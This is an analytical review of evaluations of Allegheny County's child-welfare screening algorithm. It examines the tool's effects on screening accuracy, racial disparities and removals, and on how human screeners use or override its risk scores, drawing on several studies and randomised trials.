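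Researchers can account for the trend before the tool by projecting it forward, or by using a comparison group that the tool didn't affect, in this case CPS referrals. Neither method is as good as assigning the tool at random, which Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince considered infeasible in Allegheny County. Other researchers did run a randomized trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county.

### What else changed at the hotline

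Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the timing of the launch was unrelated to any other change in how the county screened or investigated referrals. The Stanford evaluators disagree. In their 2019 evaluation they describe several "systematic changes" that came with the tool, and Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince list more in their March 2023 evaluation.

| Change other than the score | Date | What it could shift |
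|---|---|---|
| Staff no longer had to visit the home before closing a referral whose youngest child was aged 4 to 6 | 2016, with the launch | Repeat calls about closed referrals |
| Screeners began to make formal recommendations, where they had mainly gathered information for supervisors | 2016, with the launch | Screening decisions in general |
| Staff began to screen in new reports about families with an open case, which they had usually closed | September 2017, with full investigations from July 2019 | The screening rate, and the share of investigations linked to an open case |
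| Investigations that reached day 60 no longer became open cases automatically | March 2019 | Cases opened after an investigation |
| The COVID-19 pandemic | March 2020 | Nearly everything, including how many reports came in |

In their 2026 study, Rittenhouse and colleagues avoided two of these problems by leaving out families who already had an open case and stopping at referrals from September 2019, before the pandemic. They did not avoid the changes of 2016.

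### The 2019 evaluation

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared about 31,000 children on GPS referrals between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 between December 2016 and May 2018. They excluded the tool's first four months, when the software produced a score only if a child on the referral appeared in earlier county records. A newborn whose parents had long histories could therefore go without a score. The county soon dropped this restriction.

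They called a screen-in accurate if the investigation led the county to open a case, reopen an old one or link the referral to a case already open, or if the county took no further action but someone reported the child again within two months. They called a screen-out accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months.

These definitions measure the agency's later actions and new calls to the hotline, which are imperfect proxies for harm. If an investigator finds nothing wrong but a hostile ex-husband calls again five weeks later, the screen-in counts as accurate. A screen-out also counts as accurate if the child is beaten for years but nobody calls the hotline about them again. The county agency dropped new calls as an outcome in version 2 for much the same reason. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince repeated their analysis with a six-month window, and the results were in the same direction.

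The table gives their estimates after adjusting for the children's ages, race, household and risk category.

| Outcome and denominator | Before | After | Change in points (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate screen-ins, of children investigated | 43.7% | 46.6% | +2.9 (1.0 to 4.8) |
| Accurate screen-outs, of children screened out | 84.7% | 83.5% | −1.2 (−2.5 to 0.1) |
| Screen-ins, of all children on GPS referrals | 48.8% | 45.7% | −3.1 (−6.5 to 0.4) |

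The first row amounts to about 24 more accurate screen-ins a month, when the county was investigating roughly 850 children a month. The second row amounts to about 11 more inaccurate screen-outs a month, which could easily be chance. More than half of the screen-ins were still inaccurate, even under a fairly generous definition of accuracy.

At the launch, the share of accurate screen-ins was 10.2 points higher than the evaluators projected from the earlier trend. The gap then narrowed by about 0.28 points a month, which would leave a gain of between five and six points after 16 months and none after three years. The narrowing was not statistically significant, so the three-year figure is only an illustration. These gains are larger than the 2.9 points in the table because the share was already falling before the launch, and the projection assumes that it would have kept falling.

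The rule about families with open cases probably makes this result harder to interpret. From September 2017, nine months into the later period, staff screened in reports that they would previously have closed, and any of these that they linked to the open case counted as an accurate screen-in. The county had no reliable marker for these families until October 2019, after the evaluation was finished. The rule can't explain the jump at the launch because the rule came later, but it may have hidden some of the fading that followed.

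The decline in accurate screen-outs probably has a cause other than the score. It was largest among children aged 4 to 6, for whom the county had just stopped requiring home visits. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince suggest that those visits had been identifying children who needed an investigation.

Nearly all of the 24 extra children were White. The share of accurate screen-ins rose by 6.5 points for White children and fell by 0.1 points for Black children. Before the tool, investigations of Black children were slightly more likely than those of White children to count as accurate, and afterwards they were 4 points less likely. The evaluators also checked whether screeners had become more alike. Accuracy rose for ten of the 11 screeners who had handled at least 350 referrals in each period, but the spread between the 11 didn't change significantly. With so few people, the test would have detected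 only a large change.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince concluded that the tool had "a modest positive effect on some screening outcomes". That seems about right if "the tool" includes the policy changes that came with it.

### The evaluation of the LASSO version

For their later evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared the same period before the tool with referrals from late October 2019 to early October 2020, and followed each child for 180 days. By the later period, the county was using a LASSO model and the wider low-risk protocol. They grouped calls about the same child within 14 days into one episode, though over 95 percent of episodes contained a single referral. Because the two periods were more than three years apart and the later one included part of the pandemic, they adjusted for the pandemic months and used CPS referrals as a second comparison.

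The clearest change was at the top of the risk scale. Before the tool existed, staff screened in 55.8 percent of the children who would have fallen under the high-risk protocol. In 2019 and 2020, they screened in 77.2 percent of the children who did fall under it. Screen-in rates fell in every other risk category, by 7 points among children under the low-risk protocol and by a negligible 1 point among those just below the high-risk threshold. The overall rate rose by less than 2 points, from 46.6 to 48.3 percent. Staff clearly weren't ignoring the tool, since the county shifted its investigations toward the families that the model ranked highest without adding many.

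Those investigations led to services less often. The share of investigated children whose referral the county accepted for services dropped from 40 to 32 percent, and it dropped in every risk category. If the tool had been sending investigators to the families most in need of help, one might expect the share to rise. But it also fell for CPS referrals, from 20.4 to 16.6 percent, which is almost the same proportional decline, so a countywide change probably explains most of the drop. That change may have been the end of the 60-day rule, although the evaluators tried to remove the rule's effect by excluding the few investigations that lasted that long.

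The share accepted for services rose from 36.8 to 38.7 percent in the raw figures but fell after the evaluators' adjustment. The raw rise may come largely from reports on families with open cases, which staff now screened in and linked to those cases. The adjustment accounts for such families, so the adjusted figure is the better one, but it deserves some caution because the direction of the change depends on the model.

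The outcomes over the next 180 days look like this.

| Within 180 days of the first episode | After a GPS screen-in | After a GPS screen-out | After a CPS referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reported the child again | 28.2% → 26.9% | 26.5% → 25.0% | 24.5% → 25.5% |
| The county investigated a new report | 18.7% → 22.5% | 17.7% → 14.9% | 15.8% → 19.9% |
| The county accepted a new report for services | 8.1% → 10.9% | 6.5% → 3.8% | 6.3% → 6.4% |
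| A court removed the child | 8.0% → 5.3% | 2.5% → 1.0% (unadjusted) | 4.4% → 2.9% |

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince read the middle rows as evidence that screeners had become better at sorting families, because later reports were more often serious enough to pursue for investigated children and less often so for screened-out children. This reading is reasonable, but the tool also influenced what happened to the later reports. A family with a low score in March will usually have a low score in May, so staff are likely to close both calls, and the second closure then counts as confirmation of the first. The rule on open cases similarly affects the investigated group, because many of those families had an open case when the next call came. That would explain why new investigations also rose by about 4 points after CPS referrals, where the score had no role in the first decision.

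The third row is harder to dismiss. New reports that led to services became more common after GPS screen-ins and less common after GPS screen-outs, but stayed level after CPS referrals. The drop after screen-outs is also good news for the county, which was closing more of its low-scoring referrals and might have expected more repeat reports.

Removals fell by 33.4 percent among investigated GPS children, but they also fell by 33.3 percent among CPS children, for whom the tool plays no part in the decision to investigate. The simplest explanation is that the county was removing fewer children overall, so the fall among GPS children could easily be misread as an effect of the tool.

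Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the agency's summary of these results, makes the tool look more responsible for the decline than the evaluators' own text does. It describes the fall for CPS referrals as smaller and "not statistically significant (p=0.801)". The fall was smaller only in percentage points, and the agency paired this finding from the adjusted analysis with a p-value from the unadjusted rates, in which CPS removals rose slightly, from 4.19 to 4.29 percent. The adjusted fall was on the border of significance, with an interval ranging from a fall of 2.9 points to no change.

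### Racial gaps in screening

Rittenhouse and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether the tool changed the difference in how the county treated Black and White families. Two of the three authors designed the tool. The study is the most careful on race, covers the longest period, and reaches the conclusions most favorable to the tool.

They counted a referral as Black if it included at least one Black child, and as White if it included a White child and no Black child. Their main method is called difference-in-differences. The researcher measures how much the screening rate changed for Black referrals, measures how much it changed for White referrals, and subtracts. The study's simplest regression, together with the overall screening rate of 44.4 percent, implies approximately these rates:

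| Share of GPS referrals that staff screened in | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black referrals | 50.8% | 46.8% | −4.0 |
| White referrals | 39.9% | 39.2% | −0.7 |
| Gap | 10.9 points | 7.6 points | −3.3 |

The gap narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31 percent, a highly significant result. Some of the original gap reflects differences in the referrals, because Black referrals tend to include more children and more young children. When Rittenhouse and colleagues compared referrals with similar allegations, reporters, ages and risk scores, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and narrowed by 3.1 points.

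This method can't show whether the tool raised or lowered screening overall, because every GPS referral after August 2016 was subject to it. It isolates only the change in the gap between the two groups' rates, and only if those rates would otherwise have moved in parallel. The authors found no consistent trend in the gap before the launch. They got similar results when they left out families reported in the previous 12 months, and when they left out reports from the agency's own workers.

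In year-by-year estimates, the gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then partly rebounded over the following years. Among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, it shrank by 6.0 points, from 9.2, and stayed down. The high-risk protocol is the likely reason, since it sets a default that a supervisor has to override, while a score in the middle of the scale only informs the decision. The Stanford evaluators also found an early gain that partly faded, which fits this explanation.

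The racial gap among high-scoring families closed because staff investigated more families of both races, with a larger increase for White families. In Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's later evaluation, the screen-in rate under the high-risk protocol rose from 51.6 to 78.3 percent for White children and from 58.7 to 77.6 percent for Black children. High-scoring Black families were then treated about the same as White families but investigated more often than before, so this equality does little to ease the concern that the county flags too many families.

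A gap can also be justified if the children in one group are in more danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated an "unwarranted" disparity, the difference in screening between Black and White children who have the same potential for future maltreatment. They defined that potential as placement in foster care within six months if the county leaves the child at home. Nobody observes this outcome for children the county investigated, so the method produces a range instead of a single figure. The unwarranted gap was between 8.8 and 10.4 points before the tool and between 6.2 and 7.2 points afterwards, so about two-thirds of it remained.

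They also compared the racial gap in each screener's decisions before and after the tool, for 29 screeners who had taken at least 20 calls in each period. The gaps varied much less between screeners after the tool was introduced. They suggest that the tool reduced the gaps of the screeners who had the largest ones. They may be right, but a gap measured on 20 calls is mostly noise. For a screener with ten Black and ten White referrals, the margin of error is over 40 percentage points either way. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who set a much higher threshold for including a screener, found no significant change in consistency.

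### Racial gaps in removal

Before the tool, a referral involving a Black child was 3.7 percentage points more likely than a comparable one involving a White child to lead to a removal within three months. Using the same method, Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that this gap fell by 1.9 points, or about half. The tool can't order a removal, so any such effect would have to come from a change in which families staff chose to investigate.

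The county could have narrowed the gap in some other way at the same time, for example by training investigators differently. To allow for that, the authors brought in the CPS referrals and calculated a triple difference:

effect = (change in the Black–White gap for GPS referrals) − (change in the Black–White gap for CPS referrals)

The gap for GPS referrals fell by 1.8 points and the gap for CPS referrals by 0.1, a net fall of 1.7 points. This is close to the simpler estimate and counts against the idea that a general reform explains the result. But the estimate is much less certain. The county had expunged its CPS records from before 2015, so the analysis covered fewer years and had a small comparison group. The standard error is 0.9 points, which gives a 95 percent interval from a fall of about 3.5 points to a rise of 0.1. The result is significant at the 10 percent level but not at the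 usual 5 percent. The abstract's claim that the tool reduced disparities in removal is unqualified, and "probably reduced" would be fairer.

Allegheny County's summary overstates the finding. It quotes "Rittenhouse et al., (2023)", apparently an earlier version of the study, as showing that the tool eliminated 73 percent of the gap in removals within three months, but the published figure is 48 to 51 percent. The summary also lists the earlier version among "independent studies", although two of the published version's authors built the tool.

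### Missed cases and needless investigations

A smaller gap would be no improvement if the county achieved it by leaving more Black children in danger or by investigating more White families for no reason. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore counted errors in both groups. They defined a false negative as a referral that staff screened out, after which the child was placed in foster care within six months. They defined false positives in two ways, as investigations with no placement within six months and as investigations with no substantiated allegation.

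| Error, as a share of GPS referrals | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, child placed within six months | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Screened in, no child placed within six months | 37.03% | 35.58% | 42.82% | 41.20% |
| Screened in, no substantiated allegation | 21.69% | 17.82% | 24.79% | 20.22% |

Every rate fell, and the authors conclude that the tool narrowed the racial gap while improving welfare among both Black and White children. Missed cases fell by 22 percent for White referrals and 11 percent for Black ones, and the authors take this as a sign that the tool mostly added high-risk White families to the investigations. The absolute drop was the same for both groups, about 3 missed cases per 1,000 referrals. The authors used one-sided tests, and the p-value for Black referrals was 0.047, so a conventional two-sided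 test would not have found that change significant.

The rates appear to be shares of all referrals, not of investigations. If 37 percent of investigations of White families had ended without a placement, the other 63 percent would have ended with one, which is far from the truth. The denominator matters because a share of all referrals can fall simply when staff investigate fewer families. Staff did investigate fewer Black referrals after the launch. Dividing by the approximate screening rates given earlier, and assuming that the two sets of figures cover the same referrals, turns the false positives into shares of investigations:

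| Share of investigations | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No child placed within six months | 93% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| No substantiated allegation | 54% | 45% | 49% | 43% |

For Black families, investigations were more likely to end without a placement after the tool's launch than before it. Among referrals in which a child was placed within six months, the share that staff had screened out rose after the launch from about 28 to 33 percent for Black referrals, but fell from about 35 to 24 percent for White referrals. These shares depend on small differences between large percentages and could be off by a few points. Still, they give reason to doubt the claim that decisions improved equally for both groups, and they match the 2019 evaluation, in which the accuracy of screen-ins rose only for White children.

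The substantiation measure holds up better. A smaller share of investigations ended with nothing substantiated, whichever denominator is used, but among CPS referrals that share rose from about 78 to 88 percent. The measure's weakness is that substantiation is loosely defined in GPS cases, which had discouraged the tool's designers from predicting it.

Missed cases may have fallen because courts were removing fewer children across the county, which would reduce removals among screened-out children even if screening hadn't changed. The study's figures for CPS referrals imply that placements within six months fell from 5.8 to 4.3 percent for White referrals and from 10.7 to 8.6 percent for Black referrals, declines of about 25 and 20 percent. Missed cases fell no more than that, by 22 and 11 percent. The comparison is inconclusive, though, because staff never screen out CPS referrals, and the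 CPS records start five years later than the GPS records.

The results by risk level are more informative. Among referrals scoring 18 to 20, missed cases fell and investigations without a placement became more common. Both changes happen whenever an office investigates more of a group, even if it chooses the extra families at random. Among low- and medium-scoring referrals, staff left more families alone, and investigations without a placement fell while missed cases stayed about the same. This is the best evidence in the study that the tool improved anyone's judgment.

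Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the overall exchange was worthwhile. In a missed case, a child stayed in a home bad enough to lead to a later removal. The extra investigations at the top of the scale may have brought services to families who needed them, and the researchers see no reason why an investigation would harm a high-risk family more than a low-risk one. One possible reason is that many high-scoring families have already been through several investigations. The researchers' weighing of the costs is plausible, but they had no measure of what an investigation does to a family.

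### Whether a removal can count as the truth

The count of missed cases assumes that staff should have investigated whenever a child was later removed. The authors argue that mistaken removals distort a before-and-after comparison very little, because the tool is unlikely to have changed how often courts get removals wrong, and a constant error would cancel out.

Errors from judging screening decisions by later removals cancel out in a before-and-after comparison only if the standard for removal also stayed constant. Removals after CPS referrals fell by a fifth or more in both the 2026 study and the later Stanford evaluation, so either the cases became milder or the county and the courts became less willing to separate families. If the standard changed, the same child could count as a missed case in 2014 and as correctly dismissed in 2018. This problem affects the claim that children's welfare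 improved, but not the finding about the racial gap in screening, which depends only on what staff decided.

An investigation also makes a removal more likely. A screened-out child can usually enter foster care only if someone calls again and staff act on that call. Since staff see a score on the second call too, a family with few records can get a low score and be screened out both times, and a child in danger in that family will never be counted as a missed case.

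The comparison also assumes that whoever asks for a removal hasn't seen the score. In the later evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince write that around 2018 the county gave the score to its field screeners, the intake staff who visit some homes before deciding whether to investigate. They also write that when the tool arrived, the county adopted a "one caseworker" model, in which the worker who screened in a referral kept the family for the investigation. If a field screener could be that worker, some investigators did know the score. That would contradict the county agency's account that investigators never see it, and it would make the remark that the Hackneys' lawyers attribute to a caseworker less puzzling.

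## How call screeners use and override the score

Over-classification harms a family only if somebody acts on the flag. In the designers' test of version 2, slightly more than half of the flagged referrals led to no removal within two years. If supervisors recognise one of these false alarms and close the referral, it takes some staff time but doesn't affect the family. If they investigate it, the family gets a home visit. Allegheny staff investigate most of the flagged families and close the reports on the rest, so the harm depends largely on whether the reports they close are the false alarms.

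Staff can trust the tool too much or too little. Researchers call too much trust automation bias, in which people follow a tool despite having information that shows it is wrong. At a hotline, it could lead a supervisor to investigate a family because of an undeserved flag, or to close an alarming report because the score is low. Too little trust is called algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a tool, often after seeing it make a mistake, even when its forecasts are better than theirs. If everyone at the hotline ignored the score, its false alarms would harm no family, but the county would have spent more than a million dollars on a tool that had no effect.

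### When the tool displayed wrong scores

A fault in the first version of the tool gave researchers a rare chance to see how staff respond to incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined referrals from the tool's launch in August 2016 to the end of 2017. In that period, the software's queries to the county's databases wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so the model could treat a father with two recent jail bookings as having none. A smaller source of error was that people's roles in a case can change after the call, for instance when someone else becomes the suspected perpetrator.

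The researchers recomputed each score from the corrected records and compared it with the one the screener had seen. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right. They left out referrals that the county must investigate by law, families with an open investigation, and the 7.5 percent of referrals without a score.

Staff took the tool into account. They screened in about 45 percent of referrals both before and after the launch, but among those that qualified for the high-risk flag, the share rose from 58 to 71 percent. Their decisions on referrals with wrong scores show that they did not always follow the tool.

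| What the screen displayed | What it should have displayed | Share that staff screened in |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk flag | Flag or no flag (all cases) | 66% |
| High-risk flag | No flag | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same score or a lower one | About 30% |

Staff investigated families whose displayed scores were too low about twice as often as other families with the same displayed score. If they had relied only on that score, the last two rows would match. Their decisions seem to have been right, since more than half of those investigations led the county to open a case, compared with 15 percent of the others in the same band.

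This doesn't prove that anyone noticed an error. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, their longer analysis published two years later, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) acknowledge that the fault did not strike at random, so the screening decisions alone can't show why staff treated the wrongly scored families differently. A query that wrongly returns zero leaves out more of a long record than a short one, so the families with understated scores were probably in more trouble than their scores suggested, and the caller may have made that obvious. Screeners could also read the correct history in the Data Warehouse, since the fault affected only the score. In either case they used information other than the score, as the county wanted them to.

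The study is less informative about over-classification, because it counts a score as wrong only if the model would not have produced it from the correct records. A correctly calculated 19 counts as right even if the family never needed the county's attention. Such false alarms are much more common than database faults and probably harder to catch, because the records support the score and screeners can find evidence against it only in the call or in some knowledge of the family.

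Fogliato and colleagues also count only 41 undeserved flags in their longer analysis. If the 57 percent in the table comes from about that many referrals, its margin of error is around 15 percentage points either way, so the gap between 57 and 66 percent could easily be due to chance.

The longer analysis is a bit less reassuring about those 41 referrals. It compares them with others that had similar true scores, the same kinds of allegation and the same screener. The mistaken flag multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4, and the odds that an investigation then led to services or a reopened case were less than a third of those for similar referrals. Neither result meets the researchers' strict threshold for significance, but both suggest that supervisors investigated some families only because of the flag. The 2020 abstract stresses that staff resisted wrong scores even when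 doing so required a supervisor's approval. By 2022 the researchers were describing a slight tendency towards automation bias when the flag appeared, which is the fairer reading.

The evidence on missing flags is stronger. When a referral should have had a flag, staff investigated it at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. But most of those referrals still displayed fairly high scores, which would have helped staff recognize the risk.

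Fogliato and colleagues suggest that staff did so well partly because they could hear or read the allegation and look up the raw records, and because many had learned the job before the score existed. It isn't clear whether people hired since 2016 would do as well, or whether staff would have done better if the tool had explained its score instead of showing only a number. A list of inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the records themselves.

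### What screeners know about the model

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed staff at the county agency, asked them about their work as they did it, and interviewed them. Staff had used the tool for about half a decade, but many still found it a source of tension. They were more disappointed by this score than hostile to the idea of one, and thought it could have complemented their own abilities much better.

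The county had told screeners little about how the model worked. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023), which summarises the interviews with screeners, reports that they thought the tool unreliable because it sometimes behaved unexpectedly, and that they made a collaborative game of learning more about it.

A screener who makes a game of guessing the score finds out within seconds whether she was right, and she can learn a good deal about how the model behaves, such as how much a long history raises a score. But she can't learn whether the scores are accurate this way, because she almost never finds out what happened to the child. After five years she might be excellent at predicting a 17 and have no idea how often a 17 is a false alarm. She therefore can't calibrate her trust in the tool, and her opinion that it is unreliable is weak evidence about its accuracy.

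Screeners are mainly concerned with whether a child is safe now, while the score ranks the chance of a removal over two years. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), by the same research team, describes this difference as partly deliberate, since the designers wanted a long-term view to complement the screeners' short-term one. But staff were unsure how to combine the two. *AI Mismatches* (2025) lists this mismatch between what the model predicts and what decision-makers need as a basic problem with the tool.

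An override doesn't always mean that the supervisor disputes the score's forecast, which matters when counting overrides. Suppose a 15-year-old with an older sibling in foster care and eight earlier reports scores 19, and today's caller says he has stopped going to school. A supervisor might accept that a court could remove him within two years and still close the report, because nothing in it suggests he is in danger this week. If a court removes him a year later, the forecast was right, but the supervisor wasn't necessarily wrong to close the report.

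In design interviews, twelve of the county's screeners and supervisors reacted very favourably to ideas for an interface that would help them understand the tool better and give them more control and feedback.

### How caseworkers talked about a score in Douglas County

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, *Sociological Science*, 2026) instead analysed transcripts of caseworkers' meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The county was introducing the Douglas County Decision Aide, which came from the same research centre as Allegheny's tool. Like Allegheny's tool, it gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years, but it does not use the current allegation or criminal records. The county had randomly assigned some of the teams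 to see the score, and the researchers had usable recordings of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports.

The teams took about 12 minutes per report. They went through the family's history, read the allegation and discussed what to do before those with access opened the score. A researcher can therefore see from the transcript what the team thought before it knew the score.

When the score supported the team's decision, call screeners were pleased, and nobody in the transcripts questioned the score. They were mostly indifferent to scores in the middle of the scale. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me."

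The screen also displayed the percentage of children at each score who had entered care, which was under 5 percent for scores below 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20. The caseworkers discussed only the 1-to-20 score, although the percentage seems less vague than a rank. Displaying calibrated probabilities may therefore do little to correct an exaggerated impression of a high score unless the training and the screen draw attention to them.

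Teams spent the most time discussing cases where they disagreed with the score, and they nearly always kept their own judgment. They argued that the tool gave too much weight to history and to things like alcohol, or that it lacked some piece of context. One team closed a neglect report with a score of 19 after noting that the child had food and soap and had eventually got home from school. Other teams pointed out that a social worker was already seeing the family. Some of these arguments were good, since the tool used no information from the current report. Others were guesses, because few of the caseworkers knew which records the model used. Several expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model had no such data.

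Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports on which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team that had meant to close an unclear report of physical abuse took the uncertainty more seriously after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a team saw a score of 20 on a report of sexual abuse and asked colleagues with an open referral on the same child to look into the new concern. Both changes led to more investigation, and no team dropped an investigation because of a low score. A larger randomised trial in the same county also suggests that teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. People who fear missing an endangered child much more than they fear bothering a family would likely respond this way. As a result, a tool can add investigations of high-scoring reports without removing many of low-scoring ones.

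The researchers also found no significant association between scores and decisions, which they take as confirmation that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. This is weaker evidence than the transcripts. Teams that ignored the score could still agree with it if they reacted to the same history, and teams that occasionally followed it might not produce a detectable trend in 207 reports. Showing an effect would require a comparison with the teams that had no access to the score.

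Douglas County's caseworkers were new to the tool, had three hours of training, and knew that researchers were recording them. They had no rule like Allegheny's high-risk protocol, so a team that disagreed with a score of 19 could close the report. Allegheny's staff investigate flagged referrals far more often than they used to, and the protocol's default is the most likely reason for the difference.

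### A randomised trial in another Colorado county

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, tested whether a score that rarely changes a stated decision might still improve decisions. They ran a trial in a large, unnamed Colorado county, using a tool from the same centre. It lasted from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Teams of about five social workers met every weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The first time a household came up, the software randomly assigned it to a group whose scores the team could see or to a comparison group whose scores were hidden.

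Each household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The Douglas County trial instead made a new random assignment at each meeting, so a family with repeated reports could switch groups, which makes any later difference in the children's outcomes harder to detect.

The teams used the score voluntarily and wrote it in their notes for at least 73 percent of the reports where it was available. They investigated about 30 percent of reports whether or not they had the score. Grimon and Mills looked at statewide hospital records starting 30 days after each child's first report in the trial.

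| Outcome per child | Comparison group | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits involving an injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Hospital visits involving drug or alcohol exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma visits | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Visits with a confirmed maltreatment code | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Share of children in the worst 1 percent of a combined harm index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

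The injury figure amounts to roughly 80 fewer visits among the 2,300 or so children whose teams could see the score. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 43 percent fall to a 2 percent rise. The combined index, which averages six kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The last row shows the most striking result, about 20 fewer children in the worst group, but Grimon and Mills had not listed that outcome in their plan before the trial. All the changes are in the right direction, and the trial is better evidence of a benefit to children than anything from Allegheny, where nobody has randomised access to the score, though a sceptic could reasonably want to see it repeated.

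With or without the tool, the teams investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, so this result did not come from investigating the children with the highest scores. An earlier draft of the paper reported that teams with the score shifted investigations slightly away from high-scoring children, which became a widely noted puzzle. Grimon and Mills have since withdrawn that finding. It came from 544 children whose reports went to overflow meetings where nobody opened the tool, and it disappeared when they left those children out.

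Among children with the same score, teams that saw the score chose different ones to investigate. The children whose reports these teams closed later had fewer harm-related hospital visits, so the teams were closing safer cases. Investigators, who did not receive the score, found an injury on about 11 percent of the children investigated, compared with 6 percent in the comparison group.

Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's history and left the team free to concentrate on what the caller was saying and what had changed. The teams' notes support this a little. With the score available, the notes were 4.3 percentage points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new" or "prior", and 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody. The benefit came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion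 lasted more than 15 minutes.

The researchers also suggest that the teams were asking whether a visit would help, rather than how much danger the child was in. In this county, 30 percent of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the year before, and another investigation might have added little. Like the explanation about attention, this one fits the results but has little direct evidence. The researchers can't rule out that any reminder of a family's history would have worked as well as the score. They found no detectable effect on new reports or removals, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals. They thank Vaithianathan, who led the team that built the tool, for her support throughout, and her centre supplied the scores and the random assignments.

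The trial is relevant to the charge of over-classification because Grimon and Mills asked whether requiring investigation of the highest scores would have helped further. In the comparison group, where teams could not see the score, children who scored 20 and whose reports were closed had later harm about 0.6 standard deviations above the average. A mandatory rule might have caught some of them. When teams could see the score, later harm among such children was only about 0.1 standard deviations above the average. Those teams had already found most of the children a rule would have caught, so the rule would mainly have added visits to families who were doing no worse than average.

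This is a reason to doubt that Allegheny needs its high-risk protocol, though not a strong one. The estimate comes from few children and has a p-value of 0.07. Allegheny's screeners also work one report at a time, without the five-person team that debates each report in the Colorado county. Allegheny's model includes the type of allegation, which the Colorado county deliberately left to its staff, who knew exactly what the score omitted.

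In Northampton County, by contrast, supervisors used a score to decide which investigations needed closer scrutiny. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals there. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for other children. New maltreatment reports fell. Such models usually predict removal, so showing staff the score can change the outcome being predicted. Allegheny keeps the score from its investigators partly to avoid this, and Northampton's results suggest that the precaution matters.

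### What override records can show

Allegheny's supervisors must give a reason when they close a referral under the high-risk protocol, so the county has a record of how often they override the flag, who does so and why. An override rate falling towards zero would probably mean that staff had stopped exercising judgment, while a rising rate might mean that they had lost faith in the tool. The reasons can also point to a fault in the tool's design, as they did when supervisors often overrode the flag for older children with long histories.

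The record shows much less clearly how far staff depend on the tool. When a supervisor investigates a flagged family, the entry looks the same whether the flag or the caller persuaded her. In 2019 and 2020, staff investigated 77 of every 100 children under the high-risk protocol, compared with 56 of every 100 such children before staff could see a flag. On that comparison, the flag accounts for about 21 of the 77, and staff would have investigated the other 56 anyway.

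Supervisors need no special approval to investigate a family with a low score, so these overrides leave little record. There is also no record when a screener is uneasy about a call but screens it out after seeing a low score, such as a 4, although that is the error most likely to leave a child in danger.

Later outcomes are an unreliable test of whether the screener or the score was right, because the screening decision affects those outcomes. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) makes this point about hotline tools in general. An agency seldom removes a child whom nobody has visited, so most decisions to override a flag and not investigate will seem correct. Flags that staff follow will also look more accurate than they are, because some investigations lead to removals that would not otherwise have happened.

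Override rates are also hard to compare between individual workers. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that calls reach hotline workers according to their shifts, and that the kinds of calls vary by time of day and day of the week. A supervisor may override the flag twice as often as her colleagues because she works school-day afternoons. At the hotline studied in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, senior workers were far more likely to investigate than junior ones, even at the same score and on similar cases, so the override rate could change because a few senior workers retired.

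To measure the score's effect, an evaluator needs similar referrals that staff decided without it. The Colorado trial created them by random assignment. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) are using about 130,000 observations from another large American county, where a software limitation allowed the score to be displayed in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. Allegheny could get some of the same information more easily by having screeners enter a recommendation before they see the score. The county would then know when screeners changed their minds after seeing it and in which direction, but not whether the changes were for the better.

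## Which families the errors fall on

Staff investigate most of the families the tool flags as high risk, and many of those flags wrongly predict that a child will be removed from home. Critics say these needless investigations fall disproportionately on poor families, Black families and parents with disabilities. These groups overlap, but the evidence for each complaint differs, as does the county's response.

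### Poor families and public records

The Data Warehouse records public services but not private ones, so troubled professional families can go unnoticed. Eubanks also argues that a tool with access only to public records will give poor and working-class families higher scores and more scrutiny than families who buy help privately, which she calls unjust and discriminatory. She isn't asking the county to end poverty before it improves child welfare.

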